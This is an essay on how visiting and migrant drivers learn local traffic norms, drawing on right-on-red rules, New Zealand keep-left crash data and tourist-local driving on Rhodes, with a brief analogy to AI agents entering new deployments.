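# How visiting and migrant drivers learn local norms, and what this suggests for AI agents in new deployments

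## What a newcomer has to learn, and how it can be taught

In San Francisco, a driver who has stopped at a red light may turn right if the way is clear and no sign forbids it. In New York City, the same turn is illegal unless a sign permits it. Junctions in the two cities can look identical, with no sign at either, so a Californian visiting New York for the first time can break the law by doing what a careful driver does at home. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses these cities as an example of the subtle differences in local rules that make a new place hard for both human drivers and self-driving cars.

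The rule on turning right on red varies more by place than the example suggests. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* allows the turn after a full stop, once the driver has yielded to pedestrians. New York State has much the same rule, but its traffic law, reproduced in Justia's *2021 New York Laws* (2021), makes an exception for any "city having a population of one million or more". Only New York City is that large, so a driver from Buffalo can get this wrong as easily as one from California. Even in New York City, signs permit the turn in some places. Bay News 9's *More than 300 New York City streets allow right on red* (2019) counted 336 of them, including 198 on Staten Island and six in Manhattan. San Francisco is adding prohibitions one intersection at a time. *No Turn On Red Expansion* (2026), a progress map from the city's transport agency, SFMTA, showed 161 intersections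 completed by late July 2026, 12 scheduled and 34 remaining. Campaigners were still asking for a citywide ban in December 2025, in Streetsblog SF's *Open Letter to Mayor Lurie* (2025).

Visitors and migrants face hundreds of differences like this one, and AI agents face similar ones. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps toward a goal, rather than only answering questions. Its deployment is the setting in which someone puts it to work, such as a city's streets, a company or an online community, with that setting's users, rules and customs. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls self-driving cars "newcomers" that have kept to pre-established strategies instead of absorbing the local way of driving. Human drivers make a useful comparison because there are so many of them,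 police and courts record their errors, and the penalties are real. Greece alone received 27.2 million visitors in 2017, according to *Clash of cultures in Greek traffic* (Nævestad, Bjørnskau and colleagues, 2020). An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a fine works on a driver who minds paying it, whereas a penalty affects an AI agent only if there is some way for it to change what the agent does next.

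### Stated and unstated norms

A norm is a community's shared standard of acceptable behaviour, which people uphold by how they respond to breaches. A newcomer is a person or AI agent that enters a community whose norms it has not yet learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists what a newcomer has to find out: which norms exist, to whom they apply and when, and what follows from breaking them. The newcomer first has to recognise that a norm governs the behaviour. The Californian at the unsigned red light fails at this step because they have no reason to suspect that there is anything to ask.

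An explicit norm is written down or stated, such as a traffic law or a company policy. An implicit norm is one that people follow and expect others to follow without stating it, such as who gives way in practice where two lanes merge. The two can conflict. Lu and colleagues define driving culture as an informal, collective pattern of behaviour among local drivers that goes beyond traffic regulations, and they note that it sometimes conflicts with them. Survey researchers study a similar concept called road safety culture, which is the shared driving behaviour and mutual expectations of road users in a country or region.

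A descriptive norm is a person's belief about what others do, rather than what they ought to do. It may carry no obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which is a widespread habit, but not one that people keep because others do. Still, beliefs about what others do can override a norm that everyone knows.

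Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, showed this in a hospital parking garage. They either littered the floor or cleaned it, put a handbill under every car's windscreen wiper, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. In the littered garage 41% dropped it on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. When visitors first saw an accomplice drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. Disapproval of littering presumably stayed the same throughout the experiment, and only the evidence of how other people behaved changed.

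The effect of a single visible breach is much less clear. Cialdini and colleagues expected one piece of litter on a clean path to make people litter less, by drawing attention to how clean the rest was. In an amusement park, the littering rate fell from 18% to 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching resource, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to drop their own.

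### Three kinds of failure

A newcomer may break a norm because they do not know it, or because they know it but choose not to comply. They may also know it but act from a carried-over habit, a behaviour learned in the old environment that continues in the new one.

A death in England in 2019 illustrates the force of habit. Anne Sacoolas, an American who had arrived a few weeks earlier, drove out of RAF Croughton, a military base in Northamptonshire, and immediately took the wrong side of the road. She drove on that side for about 350 metres, a little under 30 seconds, until she hit and killed Harry Dunn, a 19-year-old motorcyclist. In the sentencing remarks, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Rex v Anne Sacoolas* (2022), the judge described the driving as careless rather than deliberate, because Sacoolas had not realised what she was doing, even as she came to a bend where any driver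 would naturally check. The judge did not use the word "habit", but it fits. Sacoolas evidently knew which side was right, since she told the police at the roadside that she had been on the wrong one.

Some visitors break rules by choice. Nævestad and colleagues cite a survey of 1,349 international tourists in Greece, in which 41% reported feeling less inclined to follow traffic rules while driving there and about 13% admitted to having driven drunk. About 42% thought there were too few traffic police to enforce the rules. Not all of this is necessarily defiance. A tourist who speeds because everyone else seems to is breaking an explicit norm but may believe that he is following an implicit one.

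Psychologists have long drawn part of this distinction. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, a questionnaire study of 520 drivers, the answers fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and mostly harmless lapses. Violations declined with age but errors did not, which supports the idea that they have different causes and may need different remedies. The data are self-reported, though, and dividing errors from violations does not separate ignorance from habit. That difference matters for newcomers because more information can cure ignorance but may not change a habit. An onlooker cannot easily tell the failures apart either. An illegal right turn in Manhattan looks the same whether the driver has never heard of the ban, has forgotten where he is, or is in a hurry.

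### Where the evidence comes from

The easiest way to learn a norm is to read it in a handbook or on a sign, or to hear it from a colleague. Newcomers can learn this way before they have done anything wrong. But it covers only the norms somebody has thought to state, and Lu and colleagues point out that drivers often follow local patterns without being aware of them.

Watching others fills some of that gap. People, especially children, pick up many norms without deliberate teaching, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative cognition. But they make characteristic mistakes. One is to infer that a behaviour is correct because it is common. In experiments with children and adults in the United States and China, participants who learned that a behaviour was common in a group harshly judged members who departed from it. Another is over-imitation, copying what others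 happen to do along with what the community requires. Children will reproduce every step of a demonstration, including steps they can see are pointless. Watching is also a poor way to discover a prohibition. Our Californian would have to notice that cars in Manhattan are *not* turning on red, and could just as easily conclude that they were waiting for pedestrians in the crosswalk.

Seeing someone else sanctioned helps a newcomer tell what is required from what is merely common. A sanction is any response that penalizes a breach, such as a fine, a honk, a refusal or silence. But many sanctions are hard to see. According to the encyclopedia entry, when researchers ask people to record how they respond to breaches in daily life, they seldom report confronting the offender and instead gossip or keep their distance. A newcomer is unlikely to hear the gossip. The entry also describes an argument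 that bystanders openly punish mainly breaches of codified rules, while unwritten norms rely on indirect pressure. If that is right, unwritten norms are also the ones a newcomer is least likely to see enforced.

Finally, newcomers can learn from being sanctioned themselves. They will usually notice the sanction, but they can easily misread it. In one example from Li and colleagues, a self-driving car in New York plans to turn right on red and cross traffic honks at it. Their system treats the horn as a sign that something is wrong, searches the local driver's manual for the relevant rule and cancels the turn. Without the manual, a newcomer could learn from horns to break the law. A reader told The Press Democrat, a Californian newspaper, that the cars behind honked every time the reader stopped for a newly installed red arrow. The newspaper confirmed that the reader was right to wait.

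Putting such clues together is a skill in itself. Some AI researchers study it as normative competence, the ability to infer a community's requirements from behaviour and sanctions, and to act on them.

### Briefing, supervision and graduated exposure

Briefing means telling newcomers the norms before or at the start of activity. Montreal, which also bans right turns on red, briefs drivers with large signs at the entrance to every bridge onto the island, according to *Turn on red* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Briefing is the natural remedy when newcomers don't know the rule. It should do much less for a carried-over habit, because the driver already knows the rule and needs to remember it at the right moment, though a sign on the bridge is at least well timed. A briefing can help with deliberate non-compliance only if it changes what the newcomer expects to happen, for instance by naming the fine.

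The Dunn case raised this question but did not settle it. BBC News' *Coroner calls on US to act over Harry Dunn death* reports that the US embassy told the inquest new arrivals were briefed on the dangers of driving on the wrong side, but the coroner drew attention to conflicting evidence about the training. She concluded that better driver training could have prevented the collision, according to ITV News' *Harry Dunn inquest* (2024). So a briefing may have failed to overcome a habit, or the driver may never have had a proper briefing.

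Supervision means that someone who can correct or stop the newcomer is present or reviews their actions. Of these methods, only supervision can interrupt a habit as it happens. A passenger can correct a driver in about a second by shouting "left!" as the car leaves the gate. Someone who reviews the journey that evening can correct a misunderstanding but cannot prevent that day's crash. A supervisor can also point out an implicit norm, which a handbook would not cover, at the moment it applies. A driver inclined to break the rules will probably behave while the supervisor is watching but may not afterwards.

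Graduated exposure means starting in easier or lower-stakes conditions and broadening them step by step. It is most promising for habits, because the newcomer can practise the new response while mistakes have smaller consequences, and for implicit norms, which take time to observe. Its success depends heavily on whether the easy conditions include what the newcomer has to learn. A quiet lane, for example, reduces the danger of a head-on collision but also takes away the oncoming cars that remind a driver which side to be on. Easy conditions also give someone who has decided to ignore a rule no reason to reconsider, unless moving to the next stage depends on a clean record.

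### How to count crashes

All of this is inferred from the nature of each failure. Testing it on drivers usually means relying on crash figures, and the term "crash risk" can refer to several different quantities.

The simplest statistic is a share of crashes, and its meaning depends on which crashes are counted in the total. Axios' *San Francisco supervisor wants right turns on red banned* (2023) reported that turn-on-red crashes made up 20% of injury crashes between a driver turning at a signal and a pedestrian or cyclist. Ionescu (2024), in *San Francisco Bans Right Turns on Red at 200 Intersections*, gave the same 20% as a share of pedestrian and cyclist deaths, which is a very different claim. Even a correct share reveals little about risk by itself, because a group can account for few crashes simply by being small.

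Nævestad and colleagues give 69 road deaths per million inhabitants for Greece in 2017, against a European Union average of 50 and fewer than 28 in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Dividing deaths by population works for residents but is poorly suited to visitors, because a tourist who dies on a Greek road is counted among the deaths but not the inhabitants, and because a tourist may drive for only one week of the year.

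A rate per distance driven deals with that by dividing crashes by kilometres. An invented region shows how much can hang on it:

| | Visitors | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in a year | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 10 | 200 |
| Distance per driver | 1,000 km | 10,000 km |
| Share of all crashes | 5% | 95% |
| Crashes per 1,000 drivers | 10 | 20 |
| Crashes per million km | 10 | 2 |

The visitors have half as many crashes per driver as the residents, but five times as many per kilometre. An analyst who had only the numbers of drivers and crashes would wrongly conclude that the visitors were safer, and might advise the region to spend its money elsewhere. A daily rate would exaggerate the danger instead. If each visitor stays five days and drives on all of them, the visitors' daily crash rate is about 36 times that of the residents, mostly because they do so much driving in a short stay.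 Even the rate per kilometre is an imperfect comparison, since a kilometre on an unfamiliar mountain road is harder to drive than one on a commuter's usual route.

Researchers often compare groups using a single ratio. Nævestad and colleagues cite an earlier Greek study that put accident risk at 1.08 for Greek drivers, 1.41 for Albanian drivers, 1.5 for drivers from the first fifteen EU countries and 1.93 for other nationalities. The three foreign groups therefore had roughly 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8 times the risk of Greek drivers. Nævestad and colleagues summarise this as foreign drivers having nearly twice the risk of Greeks, which is accurate only for the last group.

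An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Suppose that 60 of 100 visiting drivers involved in crashes were at fault, compared with 50 of 100 local drivers. The odds of being at fault are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the visitors and 50 to 50, or 1, for the locals, so the odds ratio is 1.5. But the visitors' probability of being at fault is only 1.2 times that of the locals. Much of the appeal of this kind of odds ratio is that it needs no data on how far people drive. However, it cannot show how often either group crashes, because it includes only drivers who were in crashes.

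## Visiting drivers in New Zealand and the limits of briefing

New Zealanders drive on the left. Anyone with a valid overseas licence can drive there for up to 12 months after arriving and must then convert it to a local one (Ministry of Transport, 2017). Since 2014, officials, airlines and rental companies have worked together to tell visitors about the local rules before they start driving, which makes New Zealand a good place to look for the effects of briefing.

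The official crash statistics classify drivers by licence, so "overseas driver" includes students and migrants as well as short-term visitors. Police recorded no status for 42% of these drivers in 2012–16. Of the rest, 77% were short-term visitors, 13% were students and 10% were migrants. The category therefore combines tourists on their first day with students who have driven in Auckland for eleven months.

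NZTA, the national transport agency, says in *Overseas licence crash statistics* that the crash database also doesn't record how long each driver had been in the country. That makes it hard to tell how quickly visitors learn. Newshub reported in *Foreign driver 'myths' debunked by report* (2016) that very few short-term visitors crash in their first few days, but this may only be because they drive little then.

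### Failing to keep left

In fatal crashes between 2015 and 2019, 40% of overseas drivers had failed to keep left, compared with 25% of New Zealanders. Few of those New Zealanders can have had a habit of driving on the right, so forgetting which side to use may not explain all of the overseas cases. NZTA lists careless overtaking, inattention and fatigue among the reasons cars end up on the wrong side.

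In the ministry's figures for all injury crashes in 2012–16, failing to keep left was a factor for 8% of overseas drivers from countries that drive on the right, 6% of those from countries that drive on the left, and 4% of New Zealanders. Drivers in the second group, such as Australians and Britons, have no wrong-side habit to carry over, so habit might explain about half of the gap between the first group and New Zealanders. Unfamiliar roads and long days at the wheel could account for the other half, since they affect visitors from everywhere.

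The difference is much bigger for crashes caused by driving on the wrong side of the road. In *A Study of Road Accidents Involving International Visitors*, Kim and Zhang found that these made up 96 of the 2,328 crashes with an overseas driver in 2010–14 (4.1%) and 369 of the 156,739 without one (0.24%), a 17-fold difference. Privacy rules prevented them from learning which driver had been on the wrong side. Their data also include only 36 fatal crashes with an overseas driver, whereas the ministry's yearly counts for the same period add up to 83. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

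### Failing to adjust

Police can also record that an overseas driver failed to adjust to New Zealand's rules or conditions. The most quoted figures, about a third of at-fault overseas drivers and about half of those in fatal crashes, come from 2010–14 and appear in a newspaper report by Gillespie and Hess (2016), in *Foreign drivers ranked in road tolls*. Later figures are somewhat lower:

| Period | Failed to adjust, all injury crashes | Failed to adjust, fatal crashes | Failed to keep left in fatal crashes, overseas drivers | Failed to keep left in fatal crashes, New Zealand drivers |
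|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–14 | about a third | about half | – | – |
| 2012–16 | 31% | 42% | 32% | 20% |
| 2014–18 | – | – | 34% | 24% |
| 2015–19 | 28% | – | 40% | 25% |

Little can be concluded from the changes. NZTA warns that its latest definition of "at fault", which includes drivers with only partial responsibility, is not comparable with earlier ones. The number of fatal crashes is also small. In 2012–16, 81 overseas drivers were at fault in fatal crashes, of whom 26 had failed to keep left and 34 had failed to adjust. A rise of six percentage points is therefore about five drivers in five years.

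The category is of limited use for studying briefing because it mixes ignorance with what may be habit carried over from home. Figure.NZ's *Fatal and injury crashes that involve an overseas licence holder* defines it to include drivers who were not used to local conditions and drivers who "didn't understand or remember" the rules. The recording is also imperfect, as the ministry's table for 2012–16 lists 50 New Zealand drivers under a heading meant for overseas drivers.

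Still, the figures suggest a rough upper limit on what briefing could achieve. Even if it had prevented every recorded failure to adjust in 2012–16, about two thirds of at-fault overseas drivers would have crashed anyway, for the same reasons locals do, such as losing control or failing to give way. Some of those who failed to give way may not have known the rule, even if the police didn't record a failure to adjust.

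### Whether visitors crash more often

This evidence does not show that visitors are more dangerous than locals. RNZ's *Foreign drivers pose no extra threat on NZ roads* (2019) reported ministry data suggesting that visitors crash less often than residents, whereas the Greek finding was that foreign drivers have a higher accident risk. Foreign drivers were at fault in 18 fatal crashes in 2017, and police judged that the driver had failed to adjust in only five of them.

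The same article acknowledged that nobody knows exactly how many foreign drivers are on New Zealand's roads. NZTA adds that nobody knows how far they drive either, so it cannot calculate their crash rate per kilometre. Overseas drivers were 4.1% of all drivers in injury crashes in 2012–16. Their crash rate per kilometre would have been about half that of everyone else if they did 8% of the country's driving, but about double if they did 2%.

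Regional figures can't fill the gap, because they mostly reflect how many tourists and residents each place has. Overseas drivers were involved in 40% of crashes in Westland, a popular tourist district on the South Island, and 5% of crashes in Auckland, but that amounted to 72 crashes in Westland and 713 in Auckland.

Visitors also drive at different times and on different roads. Only 4% of short-term visitors' crashes happened late at night, compared with 11% of New Zealanders'. Alcohol or drugs were a factor for 5% of at-fault overseas drivers and 14% of at-fault New Zealanders. But 68% of visitors' crashes were on the open road, where speeds are higher, compared with about 40% of locals'. Visitors may well be worse at keeping left but still crash less than residents overall, because they are more often sober and driving in daylight.

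The ministry's counts also imply that 73% of overseas drivers in injury crashes in 2012–16 were at fault, compared with roughly 58% of other drivers. Some of this gap may arise because visitors spend a lot of time on empty roads, where a driver who runs off the road has no other driver to share the blame with.

Overseas drivers were involved in 18 of the country's 292 road deaths in 2024 and about 100 of its 2,400 serious-injury crashes, according to Newstalk ZB's *Revealed* (2026). That is about 6% of the deaths, down from 9% in 2017, when 34 of the 378 people killed on the roads died in crashes involving a foreign driver. But the number of these fatal crashes varies widely from year to year, with 25 in 2017 and nine in 2019. The 2024 figures also count only whether an overseas driver was involved, so they cannot show whether failures to keep left have become more or less common.

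### The theory test that 97% failed

If briefing works by giving drivers knowledge, it matters what visitors know. In February and March 2019, Neil Carr and Ismail Shaheer (2019) of the University of Otago asked 284 international visitors in Queenstown, a South Island resort, to answer questions from New Zealand's driving theory tests on a tablet. Of the 58 who declined, 31 were from China and said they did not understand much English. The other 226 took the test, and seven passed by answering at least 28 of the 30 questions correctly (the university's announcement also mentions 35 questions).

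Carr told Crux that every question had caught some people out (*97% of international drivers who sat New Zealand driving theory quiz failed*), so the mistakes were not confined to one unfamiliar rule. The chairwoman of the trust that funded the study was most worried that the majority did not know the give-way rules, and that 15% were not confident they could drive safely in New Zealand. Most of the visitors had already been driving there for more than a week.

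The 97% failure rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pass mark was 93%, slightly stricter than the 32 out of 35 that the real test requires, and the visitors were stopped on holiday, whereas learner drivers revise for the test. Carr warned against "rushing to castigate" the visitors and asked how many holders of New Zealand licences would have passed, but he had not tested any. Chris Roberts, chief executive of the industry body Tourism Industry Aotearoa, called the research a "complete waste of time" and predicted that New Zealanders would have got the same result.

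Roberts may well be right about the result. Indian Weekender's *Most drivers not following basic road rules, AA research shows* (2026) reported Automobile Association research that found most drivers would not score above 70% on a basic road rules test. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but 70% is well below 93%. The Otago study therefore shows that visitors' knowledge has gaps, but not that the gaps are larger than those of locals or that they cause crashes. Carr pointed out that the share of crashes involving tourists had not risen sharply, which he took as a sign that the vast majority of tourists drive well enough to avoid crashes.

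Visiting drivers may not notice what they don't know, which should worry anyone who designs briefings. Kim and Zhang asked 205 overseas drivers, mostly students and tourists, to rank four sources of difficulty on New Zealand's roads. On average, they ranked the road rules as less difficult than weather, terrain and fatigue. The differences were small and not statistically significant overall, so this is weak evidence. But drivers who think the rules are easy have little reason to pay attention to a video about them.

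### Knowing the rule and following it

The rule to keep left differs from the rules people get wrong in a theory test, because almost every visitor has learned it by the time they drive out of a New Zealand airport. A visitor who drives on the right an hour later probably still knows the rule.

Most of the time, a driver does not need to think about which side to drive on, because once the car is on the correct side, the driver can follow the lane and the vehicle ahead. The choice comes up again after a stop or at a turn. A German driver turning right out of a car park, for example, is used to making a tight turn, close to the kerb, that ends on the right-hand side of the new road. In New Zealand the same movement ends in the oncoming lane. The driver has to suppress it while looking for traffic and working out where to go. Anne Sacoolas went wrong at this kind of point, as she drove out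 of the base at Croughton.

Gillespie and Hess quote a similar observation from Mike Noon of the Automobile Association. He said that many incidents with foreign drivers begin after they leave a rest area or an intersection, and that the error is harder to notice or correct when there is little traffic to guide them.

*The Influence of Familiarity with Traffic Regulations on Road Safety* (Alqurashi, Alyamani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 55 men aged 20 to 35 drove on simulated Australian roads, where traffic also keeps left. Twenty-one had only ever driven on the left, and the other 34 only on the right. The researchers explained the rules for intersections and roundabouts to everyone, gave them up to ten minutes of practice in a right-hand-drive cockpit and reminded them to obey all traffic laws. Each participant then followed a map through three intersections and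 three roundabouts, with no other traffic.

The 34 drivers who were used to driving on the right went against the traffic flow 27 times, while the other 21 never did. Each man passed six junctions, so the unfamiliar drivers made this error at about one junction in eight, within minutes of hearing the rules and practising them. The errors were unevenly spread, and at least one driver made four. The two groups did not differ significantly in signalling, speeding or choice of lane. The unfamiliar drivers therefore do not seem to have been worse at driving in general, which fits the idea that a specific habit interfered.

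Some of the trouble came from ignorance, though. Before the practice session, 26 of the 34 participants tried to get into the simulator on the passenger's side. When the researchers asked why, some mentioned that the setting wasn't real or said they had hesitated, but others had no idea which side was correct.

The experiment cannot show how well the briefing worked, because every participant received it. It also did not establish whether drivers who went the wrong way had momentarily forgotten the rule or never properly understood it. The researchers suggest that some may have ignored the road signs. The empty roads probably made the task harder by removing the cues that Noon describes, and nobody in a simulator risks a head-on collision. The result does show that an explanation and a short practice are not enough to eliminate the error.

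### The Visiting Drivers project

New Zealand's main attempt to help these drivers, the Visiting Drivers project, began in 2014 with a pilot in Otago and Southland. To support it, Turnbull and Flinn (2015), in *Statistical analysis of tourist crashes in southern New Zealand*, analysed injury crashes from 2010–13. In all five districts they examined, tourists' crashes disproportionately involved unfamiliarity with the country's rules or road conditions. Their first recommendation was to improve tourists' knowledge of both. They also recommended sealing the gravel roads that tourists use most or teaching tourists to drive on gravel, which a leaflet can't do even if it warns them that the surface is slippery.

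Fifteen agencies took part in the project, which NZTA led. They tried to reach visitors during planning and booking, on the flight, on arrival and on the road. The Bay of Plenty Times reported that rental companies sent emails before travel, gave instructions at the desk and showed a safety video, and that Air New Zealand played a video on flights from China. Rental companies also adopted a code of practice with standards for educating customers and assessing whether they were prepared to drive. The project included changes to the roads, such as new markings, and NZTA says the key upgrades were complete by the end of 2019.

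Much of this is briefing, but drivers see a road marking at the junction, when they are most likely to fall back on habit. The "keep left" stickers that some rental companies put in their cars have a similar advantage. A coroner called for such stickers after one fatal crash, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Coroner calls for ‘keep left’ stickers after tourist dies in wrong-lane crash*. But a driver may stop noticing a sticker after a few days.

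The briefings also miss many people. Roberts admitted that the industry cannot necessarily reach visitors who buy a car after they arrive. In crashes in 2012–16 where police recorded who owned the vehicle, only 36% of overseas drivers were in a rental. About half of the German visitors in crashes were under 25, and just 15% of those were driving rentals, so a check at the rental desk would have missed most of them. An English-only briefing would also have been little use to the 31 Chinese visitors who could not attempt the Otago test.

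TIA, the tourism industry body that took part in the project, calls it successful in its *Policy Positions*. NZTA is more cautious. It notes "relatively little change" in the crash statistics while visitor numbers rose, which it finds encouraging. But the same pattern existed before the project could have caused it. Newshub reported in 2016, from data ending in 2014, that crashes caused by foreign drivers had stayed steady for a decade despite a surge in tourism.

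The figures for failure to adjust, the problem briefing should affect most directly, are no more helpful. Figure.NZ's yearly series shows such failures in 0.6% of all injury crashes in 2006, 1.6% in 2011, 1.5% in 2014 and 1.6% in 2016. Most of the rise happened before the project, and the share did not fall in the project's first two years. The risk per visitor may still have dropped, since there were more visitors by 2016. A change in how police filled in the form could also explain the earlier rise.

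Neither NZTA's assessment nor TIA's isolates the effect of briefing, because both cover videos, rental checks and roadworks together, and neither compares briefed visitors with similar visitors who were not briefed. Crash counts would be a poor way to make that comparison. Only 157 at-fault overseas drivers failed to keep left in injury crashes in 2012–16, or about 31 a year nationwide. Even if a video prevented a third of these crashes, it could take years to distinguish the effect from chance.

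A better trial would measure errors that happen more often than crashes. Rental companies could show the video at randomly chosen branches and use tracking devices to count how often cars leave a junction on the wrong side of the road. It would be cheaper to repeat the simulator experiment, giving some drivers no briefing and showing others an arrow on the road at every turn.

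## Tourist and local drivers on Rhodes

Visitors to Greece come mainly from Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Romania. Most already drive on the right, and of these groups only the British have to change sides. But many northern Europeans have to get used to how people drive there. Nævestad and colleagues studied who adapts to whom on the island of Rhodes, where tourists and locals share the roads all summer.

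They set out four possibilities. Locals may adapt to the tourists, which they call "touristification". A Greek driver who notices that tourists stop at yellow lights, refuse small gaps in traffic and don't expect anyone to pass on the inside will do better by allowing for these habits. With enough tourists, the whole island might come to drive in a more northern European way. Tourists may instead adapt to the locals ("when in Rhodes"), because they take what they see around them as normal. If neither group changes, they may coexist peacefully or clash because each keeps misreading the other.

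More than one of these can be true. A tourist might match local speeds within a day and still be surprised by what happens at a pedestrian crossing. Local drivers also have much more time to learn, since they meet tourists every summer, while a tourist may stay for only a week.

### Measuring what drivers expect

Nævestad and colleagues measured road safety culture as descriptive norms. They asked people what they expect from other drivers in their own country, on a scale from 1 (none or very few do this) to 5 (almost all do). Seven questions covered violations and aggression: honking in annoyance, showing hostility, overtaking on the inside, driving while probably over the alcohol limit, not wearing a seatbelt, and speeding on motorways and on residential roads. Two more covered politeness and respect for traffic rules.

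They asked car drivers and motorcyclists these questions on Rhodes, in Athens and in Oslo. Tourists are much less noticeable in Athens than on Rhodes, and Oslo residents stood in for northern European tourists. The researchers also interviewed 15 people on Rhodes, 15 in Athens and six in Oslo.

| | Rhodes | Athens | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and riders surveyed | 161 | 318 | 563 |
| Violations and aggression (minimum 7) | 21.8 | 16.2 | 10.9 |
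| Average answer per question | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Compliance and politeness (minimum 2) | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

All the differences between places are statistically significant. Nævestad and colleagues describe the violations score on Rhodes as twice that of Oslo, but this understates the gap, because the lowest possible score is 7. Rhodes is 14.8 points above that minimum and Oslo is 3.9 above it. They also give the maximum as 49, but seven answers of up to 5 points each can only add up to 35. If each answer could score up to 7, the Rhodes average would be below the middle of the scale instead of at it.

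The gap between Rhodes and Athens is slightly larger than the gap between Athens and Oslo. That is odd for a measure of national culture, since people on Rhodes and in Athens were asked about the same country. They probably answered from the traffic they see every day. *Safety Culture Among Car Drivers and Motorcycle Riders in Norway and Greece* (2020), a follow-up with two Greek and three Norwegian regions, also concluded that the region matters and that the Greek island has a "unique" road safety culture. Someone who learned to drive in Athens would therefore still have something to learn on Rhodes.

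Some of the gap may come from the difference in age between the two samples. About 18% of the Rhodes sample were over 45, compared with 47% in Athens, and the comparison of scores does not adjust for this. The scores also measure only what people expect of others, and nobody observed how often drivers on Rhodes overtake on the inside.

### Whether locals adapt to tourists

Rhodes has a higher violations score than Athens. The score should be lower if tourists had made driving on Rhodes more northern European, so this result counts against touristification. It doesn't rule it out, because there is no measurement from before the tourists came, and Rhodes might have scored even higher without them.

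Nævestad and colleagues also asked 74 motorcyclists on Rhodes whether tourists drive at a different speed from locals, and whether locals change speed in the tourist season:

| | Slower | No difference | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist car drivers, compared with locals | 45% | 45% | 11% |
| Tourist motorcyclists, compared with locals | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Local car drivers, in the tourist season | 22% | 62% | 16% |
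| Local motorcyclists, in the tourist season | 26% | 62% | 12% |
| The respondent, in the tourist season | 34% | 58% | 8% |

Most respondents saw no seasonal change in local driving, including their own. The riders were more likely to say that they slowed down than that other local riders did, which suggests that some judged themselves too favorably. Those who do slow down in summer may also have no choice, because the roads are busier.

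Nævestad and colleagues say that the 45% who saw no difference between tourists' and locals' speeds could indicate some adaptation by tourists. But in two earlier surveys they cite, northern European drivers were more likely to speed than Greek drivers, who stood out more for showing annoyance and hostility. Many tourists may therefore drive as fast as the locals without having learned anything on Rhodes.

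The researchers compared the 25 riders who said they slow down with the 43 who reported no change, leaving out the few who rode faster. They tested nine possible explanations, including age, mileage, the policing that riders noticed and their expectations of other drivers. Only one was statistically significant in the full model: riders who thought tourists drove slower were more likely to slow down. That fits the idea that locals learn from meeting tourists, but it also fits riders getting stuck behind slow rental cars. The lack of a significant effect for the other eight is weak evidence that they don't matter, because a common rule of thumb for such models is about ten cases per explanation, and the 25 riders who slowed down provide fewer than three.

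In interviews, locals said that they don't adapt to tourists and that the extra traffic makes them more "aggressive" and "intense". But they also described "road entitlement" in winter, when drivers on the emptier roads may ignore other drivers and the law. So their driving changes with the seasons and may be worse in winter. The interviews can't separate the effect of tourists from that of traffic, since both decrease at the same time.

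### At the pedestrian crossing

In the clearest case of a clash, an interviewee said that tourists step onto pedestrian crossings thinking that the cars will stop, "but we never stop at pedestrian crossings". "Never" is presumably an exaggeration, but if it is roughly true, the pedestrian and the driver can each act sensibly, given what they expect, and still collide.

| | Driver keeps going | Driver stops |
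|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian loses a few seconds | Both lose a few seconds |
| Pedestrian walks | Collision or near miss | Driver loses a few seconds |

Either of two customs can work when a pedestrian wants to cross the road. In one, pedestrians walk because they expect drivers to stop, and drivers who expect them to walk have to stop. In the other, pedestrians wait because they expect drivers to keep going, so drivers have no reason to slow down. Each custom lasts because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Trouble starts when a tourist walks because drivers at home stop, and a driver keeps going because pedestrians on Rhodes wait.

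Even if the law gives the pedestrian priority, the danger remains, because the pedestrian has to predict what the driver will actually do. The pedestrian also bears nearly all of the harm, and a driver who sees someone already on the crossing and doesn't brake can hardly blame a mistaken expectation.

Tourists on foot could learn this norm quickly. If a near miss is 100 times as bad for a pedestrian as waiting for a car to pass, it makes sense to step out only when the pedestrian is more than 99% sure that the driver will stop. A tourist who has seen thousands of drivers stop at home may well be that sure, but will not be after two cars on Rhodes have driven past without stopping. Nævestad and colleagues expect both sides to learn from such encounters. However, the first encounter is the dangerous one, and new tourists who have not yet had it keep arriving, so the clash can last all summer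 even if each tourist learns within a day.

In this mistake, the tourist carries over an expectation about other people, whereas some visitors to New Zealand carried over a habit that put them on the wrong side of the road. Locals on Rhodes complained of the same expectation on the road, where tourists "assume that we drive as they drive". One sentence of briefing might correct it, but that sentence would have to say that drivers on Rhodes often don't stop, and a tourist board may be reluctant to print that.

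Most tourists would not see it anyway. *International Tourism and Road Safety in Greece* (Bellos, Yannis and Nathanail, 2019) reports a survey of tourists in Athens, Thessaloniki and Chania, a city on Crete. Of these tourists, 46% had looked up road safety information before or during the trip, but only 8% had found any from official Greek sources.

### Who is at fault in crashes

Riders on Rhodes did not think that good manners made tourists safe. When the researchers asked what other differences they saw in tourists' driving, 43 of the 74 riders commented. In 18 comments, riders called tourists careless, dangerous or poor drivers, and in 11 they said that tourists didn't know the roads. In nine, they described a different mentality, such as being calmer or following the rules more closely. One rider wrote that tourists "are more polite, but they cause more accidents".

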